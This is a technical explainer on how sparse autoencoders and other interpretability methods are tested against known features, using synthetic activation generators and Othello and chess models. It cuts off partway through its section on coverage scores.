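# Testing interpretability methods against known features: how the reference concepts are chosen and how the choice affects the result

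## What feature-discovery methods look for, and why they are hard to check

Feature-discovery methods are interpretability techniques for finding the units in which a neural network represents its inputs. The best-known, the sparse autoencoder, learns candidate units from the numbers the network computes internally, without anyone specifying what to look for. It returns a long list of candidates, and researchers then have to judge how good the list is.

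In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied a language model trained on the text records of 16 million human chess games. Given the text of a game so far, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", the model predicts how it continues. It never receives a picture of the board or the rules, yet 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal, so it presumably keeps track of the pieces somehow. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the model's internal activations, some with 4,096 units and some with 8,192. Some units respond to things a chess player would recognise, such as a knight on f3 or a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Many others respond to surface details of the text, such as particular characters. Nobody has a list of the features the model really uses, so nobody can mark each unit right or wrong.

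### Activations, features and superposition

A network of this kind processes its input through a stack of layers, and at each layer it has a vector of numbers, called the *activation*, for each piece of the input. In the chess model, each activation has 512 entries. Later layers compute from these activations, so the activations must contain whatever the model has computed about the game by that point.

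A single neuron, meaning one entry in a layer's vector of activations, often has no single clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's favoured explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. (For now, a feature is whatever unit the network represents things in.) A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction if the directions overlap slightly. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in tiny networks that had to represent five features in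 two dimensions. When every feature was active on every input, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature also picks up traces of the features that overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number, *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. When *h* is 1, only the first feature is present, and when it is −1, only the second is. When *h* is 0, either neither or both are present, and *h* alone cannot distinguish the two cases. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, both occur on one input in 400. Reading positive values of *h* as the first feature and negative values as the second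 then recovers about 95% of the variance of each. The best purely linear reading recovers half, however rare the features are. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, and the method reading them can apply a simple nonlinear step.

Feature-discovery methods rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. As evidence against the strong version, they cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and a type of recurrent network that encodes a word's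 place in a sequence by concentric shells. The circles are disputed evidence, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that they can also arise when a network compresses features that are each linear on their own. Hardly anything could refute the weak version. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity becomes definite only when it names the model, the place within the model, the feature and the dataset. The result can depend on the dataset, for example. With older word vectors, a simple rule of vector arithmetic solved 75% of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30% in a larger one.

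### Sparse autoencoders and linear probes

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) takes the hypothesis at its word. It rebuilds each activation **x** as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

The vectors **d**ᵢ are directions of length one, and together they form the *dictionary*. The number *f*ᵢ(**x**), which is never negative, gives the amount of direction *i* in this particular activation, and **b** is a constant offset. Each *f*ᵢ with its direction is one *latent*. To compute the amounts, the standard SAE subtracts **b** from the activation, multiplies the result by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant and sets every negative result to zero. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise a loss, which is the average over many activations of

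$$\lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(f_1(\mathbf{x}) + f_2(\mathbf{x}) + \dots\bigr)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which drives most of the *f*ᵢ to zero on any given input. The constant λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking every *f*ᵢ and lengthening every **d**ᵢ to match.

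The chess dictionaries are small by current standards. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary with about 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. On average, fewer than 300 of the latents were active at a time. Stronger algorithms exist for the same problem, but Bricken and colleagues chose an SAE partly because it can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access.

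To train a *linear probe*, the researcher first picks a property, such as "there is a knight on f3", and labels many activations according to whether it holds. Training then finds a weight vector **w** and a constant *c* such that **w**·**x** + *c* is positive when the property holds and negative when it does not. A probe can find only properties the researcher thought to look for, whereas an SAE needs no labels but leaves its latents unnamed.

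A successful probe shows that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read a wide range of input properties even from networks with random weights. Nor does a failed probe prove that the information is absent. In the example of two features sharing one number, a linear probe does badly on both, but a slightly more capable probe recovers them almost perfectly.

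Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits among its meanings, and reports that the most common is a dictionary element of an SAE. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect how the network expresses it. Part of the confusion is long familiar in philosophy, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies the standard remedy of separating the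 vehicle of a representation (the thing in the network that represents) from its content (what it represents).

From here on, a *feature* is a unit the network itself uses to represent something. A *latent* is one learned unit of an SAE, and it may or may not match a feature. A *concept* is a property of the input that a researcher has specified. For example, "there is a knight on f3" is a concept whether or not the chess model has a feature for it. Barez and colleagues use "concept" more broadly, to include concepts that no human could name.

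### Scores that need no labels

Machine learning usually offers an easy measure of success, but Bricken and colleagues had "yet to find anything satisfactory" for showing whether an SAE was working. Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues still lacked a "gold-standard method". Researchers have made do with scores that don't require a list of correct answers.

The simplest measure is the reconstruction error. Papers often convert it into *explained variance*, which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations, so a value of 1 means a perfect copy. They also report *L0*, the average number of latents active on one input. The goal of training is a low L0 with a small error.

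*Loss recovered* measures whether the copy is good enough for the network to go on working with. The researcher replaces the real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, lets the remaining layers run, and records the prediction loss:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here H_orig is the model's ordinary loss, H* is its loss when it runs on the reconstruction, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 6.0, the SAE has recovered 90% of the loss. Some researchers use the average activation instead of zeros, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing figures computed in these two ways.

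The remaining score is based on what a latent means. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes a short explanation. The score is how well a model can use that explanation to predict where the latent will fire. Templeton and colleagues also had a language model grade, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated a latent fitted its description.

An SAE can do well on all of these measures and still have the wrong units. Loss recovered depends only on the reconstructed vector, so two dictionaries that reconstruct the same vectors get the same score even if they divide them into different latents. Sparsity can even favour the wrong division. Suppose that two features have directions at right angles and always occur together, each with strength 1, in the SAE's training data. Two separate latents incur a sparsity penalty of 2 and add 2 to L0. A single latent pointing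 halfway between them, with strength √2, reconstructs exactly the same vector but incurs a penalty of about 1.41 and adds only 1 to L0. If the network's later layers read the two features separately, the merged latent misdescribes the network despite its better sparsity scores.

Experiments support this worry. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of the four types explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features. Scores for machine-written explanations were little better as evidence. On real language models, SAEs with some parts held at or near random values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. In the chess study, the label-free scores did not distinguish dictionaries of 4,096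 latents from those of 8,192, although the larger ones matched facts about the board more closely.

Label-free scores are still useful for discarding SAEs that reconstruct activations badly. Karvonen and colleagues found that the dictionaries that best captured the board also reconstructed activations well with few latents. But good reconstruction doesn't establish that an SAE has found the right units. To check that, researchers need something outside the SAE to compare it with.

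### Scoring latents against known concepts

The usual comparison treats a latent as a detector for a concept. Since a latent's output is a number, the researcher first chooses a threshold above which it counts as firing; Karvonen and colleagues try several fractions of the latent's maximum and keep the best. Suppose that there is a knight on f3 in 200 of 1,000 positions, and that a latent fires in 150 of the 1,000, rightly in 120. Its *precision*, the share of its firings that are right, is 120/150, or 0.80. Its *recall*, the share of the knights that it catches, is 120/200, or 0.60. The *F1 score* combines the two as their harmonic mean:

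$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.60}{0.80 + 0.60} \approx 0.69$$

Accuracy would overstate how well the latent detects the concept. The latent is correct at 890 of the 1,000 positions, but one that never fired would be correct at 800. F1 does not count positions where the latent is correctly inactive, which matters because most concepts worth testing are rare.

Bricken and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, under the names specificity and sensitivity, for a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training data but 81% of the places where the latent fires, and 98% of those where it fires strongly. The latent's recall is weaker. In several examples it does not fire on the Arabic prefix "al-", where a second latent fires instead. Someone who scored only the first latent would wrongly conclude that the dictionary had missed part of the concept, because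 the dictionary splits the concept between the two latents.

To test a whole dictionary of latents, researchers need a list of concepts to score it against, called a *reference concept set*. These lists come from four sources. The first is synthetic data. Elhage and colleagues invented their input data because no ground truth for features existed, and benchmarks such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026) now generate activations from known directions on a larger scale. The second is the rules of a game, since a short program can work out from the moves whether, for example, a knight stands on f3. The third is the analysis of a task. Earlier studies of the small language model GPT-2 established which facts about the names matter for predicting "Mary" in sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", and those facts can serve as the list. The fourth is human labels for ordinary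 text, such as film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative.

Only the generator's list is complete, because the researcher built the activations from it. This makes it the natural place to test the scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) requires a sound label-free score to rise with an SAE's true quality wherever that quality is known. The other three sources apply to networks that learned their own features, but there the list consists of what a person thought worth naming. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their chess scores are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions. A latent that matches nothing on the list may correspond to a feature that chess players have no word for, and the model may never have represented a concept that no latent matches. A network may not even have a single correct list of features for the reference set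 to approximate.

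## Synthetic activations whose features are known

A researcher who writes a program to generate activations knows every feature in them. David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso did this on a large scale in *SynthSAEBench*, released in February 2026. Their program produces vectors that resemble a language model's activations without using a neural network, and researchers train SAEs on these vectors as they would on real activations. Earlier studies also used synthetic data, but often with fewer than ten features, and their results were hard to compare because each study had its own set-up.

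Another approach is to plant known patterns in the inputs and train a network on them. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, tested a method for time-series networks this way, and had to assume that the trained networks relied on the planted patterns. Generating the activations directly avoids this assumption, but no later layers use these activations. The known directions are therefore only stand-ins for features, and the test cannot show whether a latent plays the right part in a network's computations.

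### How the generator makes an activation

The program first generates the true directions by drawing *N* random vectors in *D* dimensions, scaling each to length one, and adjusting them slightly to reduce their overlaps. The standard configuration has 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions. The usual measure of overlap is *cosine similarity*, which for vectors of length one is their dot product. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the standard configuration, the absolute cosine between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15.

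For each new activation, the program then decides which features fire. Feature *i* has a firing probability *p*ᵢ, which ranges from 40% for the most common feature to about 0.05% for the rarest. The program draws a number *g*ᵢ for every feature from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the feature fires if

$$g_i > \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the Gaussian curve. The threshold is about 0.25 for a feature that fires 40% of the time and 3.29 for one that fires 0.05% of the time. If the *g*ᵢ were independent, the features would fire independently. Instead, each *g*ᵢ is partly a weighted sum of 25 random numbers that all the features share, so some pairs fire together more often than chance would predict and others less often. These correlations are weak: between two *g*ᵢ they are typically around 0.05 in either direction.

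Trees create a stronger kind of dependence between features. The program arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each running from a root to its great-grandchildren, with four children per parent. A tree might contain "animal", with "dog" and "bird" as its children and "golden retriever" under "dog". A child can fire only when its parent does, and only one sibling can fire at a time. If several would fire at once, the program keeps one at random. These rules alone would make children fire too rarely. For example, if a parent fires 10% of the time and its child is meant to fire 2% of the time, drawing the child independently at 2% would leave it firing only 0.2% of the time. The program therefore draws the child at 20%, with a further correction for competition between siblings.

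Each feature that fires receives a strength, *c*ᵢ. The program draws it from a Gaussian distribution and replaces any negative result with zero. The mean falls from 5 for the most common features to 4 for the rarest. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's. Finally, the program adds everything up:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{t}_i + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **t**ᵢ is the true direction of feature *i*, *c*ᵢ is zero for every feature that did not fire, and **b** is a small constant offset. On average, about 34 features fire in each activation. The activations have an average length of 28, like those at layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small language model.

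Recovering the strengths from **x** would be easy if the true directions were all at right angles. Projecting **x** onto **t**ᵢ would then give *c*ᵢ exactly. With overlapping directions, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) sets out, the projection gives (leaving out the offset)

$$\mathbf{t}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} = c_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (\mathbf{t}_i \cdot \mathbf{t}_j)\,c_j$$

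The sum is the interference from the other active features, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call superposition noise. In the standard configuration it is typically about 1, compared with feature strengths of 4 to 5, so it is noticeable but seldom large enough to make an absent feature look present.

The SAEs in the benchmark have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they believe an SAE for a language model always has fewer latents than the model has features.

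### Two scores for recovery

Since the true directions are known, a score can compare them with the learned ones. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) pairs latents with true features, one to one, in whichever way makes the total absolute cosine similarity as large as possible, and then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{t}_i \rvert$$

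*L* is the number of latents and **d**ⱼ is the direction of latent *j*. In the standard configuration, the average covers 4,096 pairs and excludes the 12,288 unpaired features.

An SAE can have a moderately high MCC without finding any of the true features. Suppose there are two true directions, **a** and **b**, at right angles, and an SAE has learned (**a** + **b**)/√2 and (**a** − **b**)/√2. The absolute cosine between each learned direction and each true one is 1/√2, so either pairing gives an MCC of about 0.71. In the benchmark's 768 dimensions, a dictionary with two thirds of its latents exactly right and the rest pointing in random directions would have about the same score. Because MCC is an average, it helps to look also at the distribution of the individual cosines, which differs between the two cases.

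The other score measures how well latents detect the true features. The benchmark matches each latent to the true feature whose direction it most resembles, then reports the average F1 score over all latents. Several latents can be matched to the same feature. A separate score, uniqueness, is the number of different features among the best matches divided by the number of latents.

F1 and MCC can disagree, as the same two-dimensional example shows. Let each feature be present in 5% of activations, independently, with strengths from the same distribution, and let a latent fire whenever the activation has a positive projection onto its direction. The latent (**a** + **b**)/√2 fires if either feature is present, which happens in 9.75% of activations. As a detector of **a**, it has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.68. The latent (**a** − **b**)/√2 fires only when **a** is present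 and stronger than **b**, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.975 and its F1 is 0.99. It detects **a** almost perfectly even though its direction is 45 degrees away from **a**. This latent might be good enough for telling when **a** is present, but moving the activation along its direction to strengthen or remove **a** would also change **b**.

### Results by type of SAE

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE, training each at several values of L0 between 15 and 45. The standard type uses the sparsity penalty described earlier. In a *JumpReLU* SAE, a latent fires only above a learned threshold. A *BatchTopK* SAE has no penalty. It keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of activations, enough to give a chosen average number per activation. A *Matryoshka* SAE is a BatchTopK SAE trained to reconstruct the activation as well as it can from the first 128 latents alone,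 from the first 512, from the first 2,048 and from all 4,096. This pushes common, general features into the early latents. A *Matching Pursuit* SAE selects latents one at a time. It takes the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder.

*SynthSAEBench* reports that Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, with the highest MCC and F1 (peak F1 of about 0.88), even though they reconstructed activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did badly on both recovery scores. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs scored similarly to each other on all three measures.

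A further experiment suggests a reason. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, so that the directions overlapped more in the smaller spaces. As overlap increased, explained variance fell for the other SAE types but rose for Matching Pursuit, even though its MCC and F1 fell. This is probably because some latent in a crowded space will always happen to fit part of what remains of an activation, and choosing latents one by one finds many of these accidental fits. Each fit lowers the reconstruction error, which is all that training measures. This may also partly explain why the simple one-step encoder of an ordinary SAE is so hard to improve on.

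Linear probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. None of the SAEs came near that score at any L0. Raising L0 improved their recall but lowered their precision.

The MCC scores need a different standard of comparison, because training can tilt the latents' directions when an SAE has too few of them. If a feature has no latent of its own, a latent for another feature that often occurs with it can reduce the reconstruction error by pointing partly towards both. To estimate the size of this effect, Chanin (2026), in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, supplied the true strengths and trained only a dictionary of 4,096 directions, which reached an MCC of about 0.87. The best SAE in the original study had reached 0.78, so much of its shortfall from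 a perfect score was due to the width and the training objective. The same explanation does not apply to F1, because later SAEs of the same width have matched the probes on that measure.

### Two more crowded tests

The synthetic experiment of Korznikov and colleagues, mentioned above for its low recovery rates, used a simpler generator but packed the features much more tightly, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 features active at a time. The features fired independently, with no tree structure, and their strengths varied around 1. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and a target L0 of 20. For each true feature, the researchers measured its cosine similarity to the nearest latent.

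In one version of the experiment, every feature fires with the same probability, 0.625%. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. A fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. It differs from BatchTopK only in keeping the same number of latents for every activation, instead of the same number on average. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this stricter limit makes training less likely to arrive at another way of reconstructing the data. This conjecture is slightly surprising because the number of features present varies from one activation to the next, with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

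In the other version, firing probabilities range from about three in a million to 6%. TopK recovered 43% of the features, compared with 7–9% for the other three types. All four found mainly the most frequent features. The rare features contribute so little to the average reconstruction error that an SAE can miss nearly all of them and still reconstruct activations fairly well.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four types of SAE on the SynthSAEBench data, and their ranking conflicts with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. With 100 latents active, the average cosine between features and their nearest latents was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka SAEs had ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study, which did not test TopK. The two teams used different scores and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had also tuned several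 settings to this data and devised a new training term for Matryoshka SAEs to revive latents that had stopped firing. It is therefore hard to tell how much either ranking reflects the type of SAE rather than the details of training. Korznikov and colleagues saw no sign of TopK's advantage in a real language model.

In a third experiment, reported in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) placed 256 features in 64 dimensions, with about 8 active at a time, and trained 200 standard SAEs under ten combinations of settings. In most of these combinations, some features could fire only when a partner did. No run met the strict criterion for success, which required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine of at least 0.95. Across all runs, the SAEs made 215 of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent. The typical feature's best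 latent had a cosine between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, compared with about 0.34 for random directions.

The reconstructions were nonetheless almost perfect, because an SAE with more active latents than dimensions can rebuild a 64-dimensional vector from nearly any collection of directions. Between 75 and 123 latents were active on an average input, at least about ten times the number of features. Doubling the training time made no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it, and none of 3,300 further runs with a more usual training procedure produced full recovery either.

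Plascencia looked for latents that merge two features, one of which never fires without the other. In theory, the SAE with the lowest possible loss merges such features, much as in the example of two features that always occur together. None of the 200 SAEs contained a merged latent by Plascencia's definition, so training had apparently not reached the solution that the theory describes. Working out which dictionary minimises the loss may therefore be a poor way to predict which dictionary training produces.

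### How hard is each test?

The three generators differ greatly in how many features they represent per dimension. They can be roughly compared using a rule from compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements. If *k* of *N* features are active, about *k* ln(*N*/*k*) dimensions are enough to work out which ones are active and how strongly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) states the rule only up to a constant factor, but its worked example has a million features, 100 of them active, and about 920 dimensions, which implies a natural logarithm and a constant of 1. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) gives the same threshold.

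| | *SynthSAEBench* | Korznikov and colleagues | Plascencia |
|---|---|---|---|
| True features (*N*) | 16,384 | 3,200 | 256 |
| Active on average (*k*) | 34 | 20 | 8 |
| Dimensions needed, *k* ln(*N*/*k*) | 210 | 101 | 28 |
| Dimensions available | 768 | 100 | 64 |
| Available ÷ needed | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Recovery | Best MCC 0.78 | Almost none for three types; 99.9% for TopK (equal firing probabilities) | No full recovery in 200 runs |

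By this measure, SynthSAEBench is well within the boundary, while the activations of Korznikov and colleagues lie right at it. SynthSAEBench also has less interference. In the 100-dimensional activations of Korznikov and colleagues, the interference in a single projection is typically about half the strength of a real feature. Over 3,000 features are inactive at any moment, and on a typical input more than fifty of them would give a higher reading than an average active feature. In SynthSAEBench, fewer than one input in ten would have even one such inactive feature. An SAE encoder, which computes each latent in one step, therefore has a much easier task on SynthSAEBench.

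But the rule alone cannot explain the failures. TopK recovered nearly every direction from the same data on which three other types of SAE failed, so the data contained enough information. Plascencia's SAEs had more than twice the dimensions that the rule requires and still failed. The rule also assumes that the true directions are known and only the strengths must be found, whereas an SAE has to learn both.

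In synthetic experiments, Barin-Pacela and colleagues separated the task of learning feature directions from that of estimating feature strengths. They replaced the SAE's one-step encoder with an iterative procedure that searches for the best sparse combination of directions for each input. With the true directions, this procedure recovered the strengths almost perfectly at every scale they tried. With the directions an SAE had learned, it still fell short, because those directions were substantially wrong and better estimation of the strengths could not compensate. A comparison of dimensions can therefore show that a test is close to the limit of what any method could recover, but it does not predict whether a given SAE will learn the right directions.

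### What failure and success on synthetic data imply

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their generator a lower-bound test for SAEs, not a faithful copy of a language model. SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which the synthetic data satisfies by construction. The researchers argue that an SAE that fails on this data is unlikely to succeed on a real model, where the hypothesis may be only partly true. The SAEs they tested fell short even on this perfectly linear data, so they place the bottleneck in the design and training of SAEs. They offer this result against the common defence that SAEs do poorly because language models do not represent everything linearly.

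The results show that nonlinearity is not needed to explain the failures, but real models may still have it, and SAEs may suffer from both problems. Also, failure on an artificial test is a bad sign only if the test is no harder than the real task in the ways that matter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that their directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with activations of roughly 2,000 dimensions. Nobody knows how many features that model has, so the true overlap could be smaller or larger.

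This assumption is more doubtful for the experiment of Korznikov and colleagues. They say that a more realistic test could only be harder, because theirs leaves out the correlations found in real networks. They chose 32 features per dimension to match common practice, including their own SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, which have 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. But the same ratio crowds features less in a larger space. If Gemma-2-2B had exactly 73,728 features, with 160 active at a time (one of the L0 values they used), the rule would require about 980 dimensions, fewer than half of those available. The synthetic activations have no such margin. Their independent features make the test easier than one on a real network, but the crowding makes it harder, and these two differences may not cancel out.

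A good score on synthetic data is weaker evidence than a bad one, because the benchmark is built on the same assumptions as SAEs. The generator builds activations from sparse sums of fixed directions, SAEs look for such sums, and MCC compares the two sets of directions. Some language models appear to represent the day of the week as a position on a circle, but the generator contains no such features. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether a method can find a circle or would split it into seven separate latents. The choice of generator may also favour one type of SAE over another, since the types differ in the arrangements of features they can pick out. For example, two thirds of the features in SynthSAEBench belong to trees, where general features have more specific ones beneath them, and the nested design of Matryoshka SAEs suits this arrangement.

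Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of this. The limitations they list include the assumption of linear directions, the simplified correlations and trees, and "unknown unknowns", meaning properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns already seen on language models: Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on those tests, and probes beat SAEs. These agreements make the benchmark more credible as a place to look for causes, but they concern only the direction of each effect. The Matryoshka result also depends on training choices, since Korznikov and colleagues obtained the opposite ranking. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the benchmark to check other scores by comparing a perfect SAE with deliberately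 damaged ones, which doesn't require the benchmark to resemble a language model closely.

An experiment from March 2026 tested how much a high score on SynthSAEBench means. Chanin told Claude, Anthropic's language model, to improve the results and left it to run experiments in a loop. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and reached 0.97 within another day, matching the probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84, close to the estimated ceiling of 0.87. One of the main improvements was an encoder that refines its first estimate of the strengths over a few steps, an idea Claude took from a 2010 paper on dictionary learning. More steps raised the explained variance but made the latents track the true features less well, as with Matching Pursuit.

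So the original shortfall in F1 was not a permanent limit of SAEs, but it is unclear whether the new design is better at finding features in general. When Chanin tried the changes on language models, the results were mixed and noisy, and the new encoder seemed to break at the setting that had worked best on synthetic data. Chanin thought Claude had probably overfitted its solution to one generator, and proposed next using a collection of generators with different properties, so that an improvement would have to hold across all of them.

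## Board games as testbeds

Unlike synthetic activations, a network trained on board games contains features it learned itself, and the games are simple enough that a short program can compute most of the information the network needs. Karvonen and colleagues chose board games because positions are explicit and objective, and facts about them are easy to list. They used two existing networks, one trained on Othello and one on chess.

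### Positions that the networks never receive

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input is a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, in the order of play. The list doesn't include the discs' colours or which discs a move flips. The trained network's top prediction is illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves (a quarter of the game tree), still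 had an error rate of only 0.02%.

A program can replay the moves and label every square, so probes for the board position are easy to train. Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, but these got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Slightly larger, nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7% wrong, and the researchers concluded that the network does not represent the board in a simple linear form.

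*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) overturned that conclusion by changing the labels. It labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, and linear probes then read the board accurately. A disc is black if it is mine and Black is to move, or if it is yours and White is to move. Its colour therefore depends on a combination of two facts that a linear probe cannot compute. The same problem would affect a test of SAEs. A latent that perfectly tracked "my disc on F4" would look like a poor detector if the reference concepts were defined in terms of black and white. Karvonen and colleagues avoid the problem by reading the activations only when White is about to move, so that "white" and "mine" mean the same thing.

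The chess network has the same number of layers and dimensions. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained it on the 16 million human games from the website Lichess, which it reads one character at a time. After the sixth layer, linear probes correctly identify the contents of 99.1% of squares. They reach 75.0% on a network with random weights, partly because so many squares are empty.

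Karvonen also tested whether the network uses this information. For a piece that the network was about to move, Karvonen subtracted the probe's direction from the activations and left the text of the game unchanged. This raised the share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece from 41.0% to 90.4%. Li and colleagues had obtained similar results in Othello by changing the state of a single square. Since the networks represent the position and their moves depend on it, it is reasonable to look for the position in an SAE's latents.

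### The two concept sets

Karvonen and colleagues define a *board state property* as a function that takes a position and returns 1 or 0. Their first set has one property for each combination of piece and square. Chess has 12 kinds of piece (six for each colour) and 64 squares, which gives 768 properties, but 32 of them are always 0 because pawns never stand on the first or last rank. Othello has two kinds of disc and 64 squares, which gives 128. Neither set includes properties for empty squares.

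The second set covers chess strategy and has 14 concepts. Twelve are single questions about the whole board, such as whether the player to move is in check, still has a queen, or can castle, or whether there is a pin (a piece that cannot move without exposing its king to capture). The other two concepts have a separate property for each square: whether the opponent threatens it, and whether the player can legally move there. Three of the researchers, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and Jannik Brinkmann, selected and programmed the properties, using their knowledge of chess and an earlier study of the human concepts that the chess program AlphaZero had learned. They made no strategy list for Othello because the network was trained on random moves, which contain no strategy to learn.

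The rules of chess largely determine what the first list contains, since the placement of the pieces mostly defines a position, but they do not determine how to divide a position into features. A network might represent common groups of pieces, or a piece's distance from the edge, and still have all the information needed to predict legal moves. One latent in the chess study responds to a knight on e2 when Black is to move and on e7 when White is to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it detects an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. The strategy list involves more choice, because a different group of chess players might have included passed pawns or open files.

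### How coverage and board reconstruction work

Both scores treat each latent as a yes-or-no detector, in the way described earlier. Let *f*ᵢ(**x**) be the strength of latent *i* on activation **x**, and let *f*ᵢᵐᵃˣ be the highest strength it reaches in a large sample. For a threshold *t* between 0 and 1, the detector is

$$\phi_{i,t}(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f_i(\mathbf{x}) > t\, f_i^{\max} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

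If a latent's maximum strength is 10 and the threshold *t* is 0.2, the latent counts as firing when its strength is above 2. The thresholds run from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and the best is usually 0.2 or lower.

*Coverage* measures how well single latents match single properties. For each property *g* in a concept set *G*, it takes the F1 score of the best latent, and then averages over the set:

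$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

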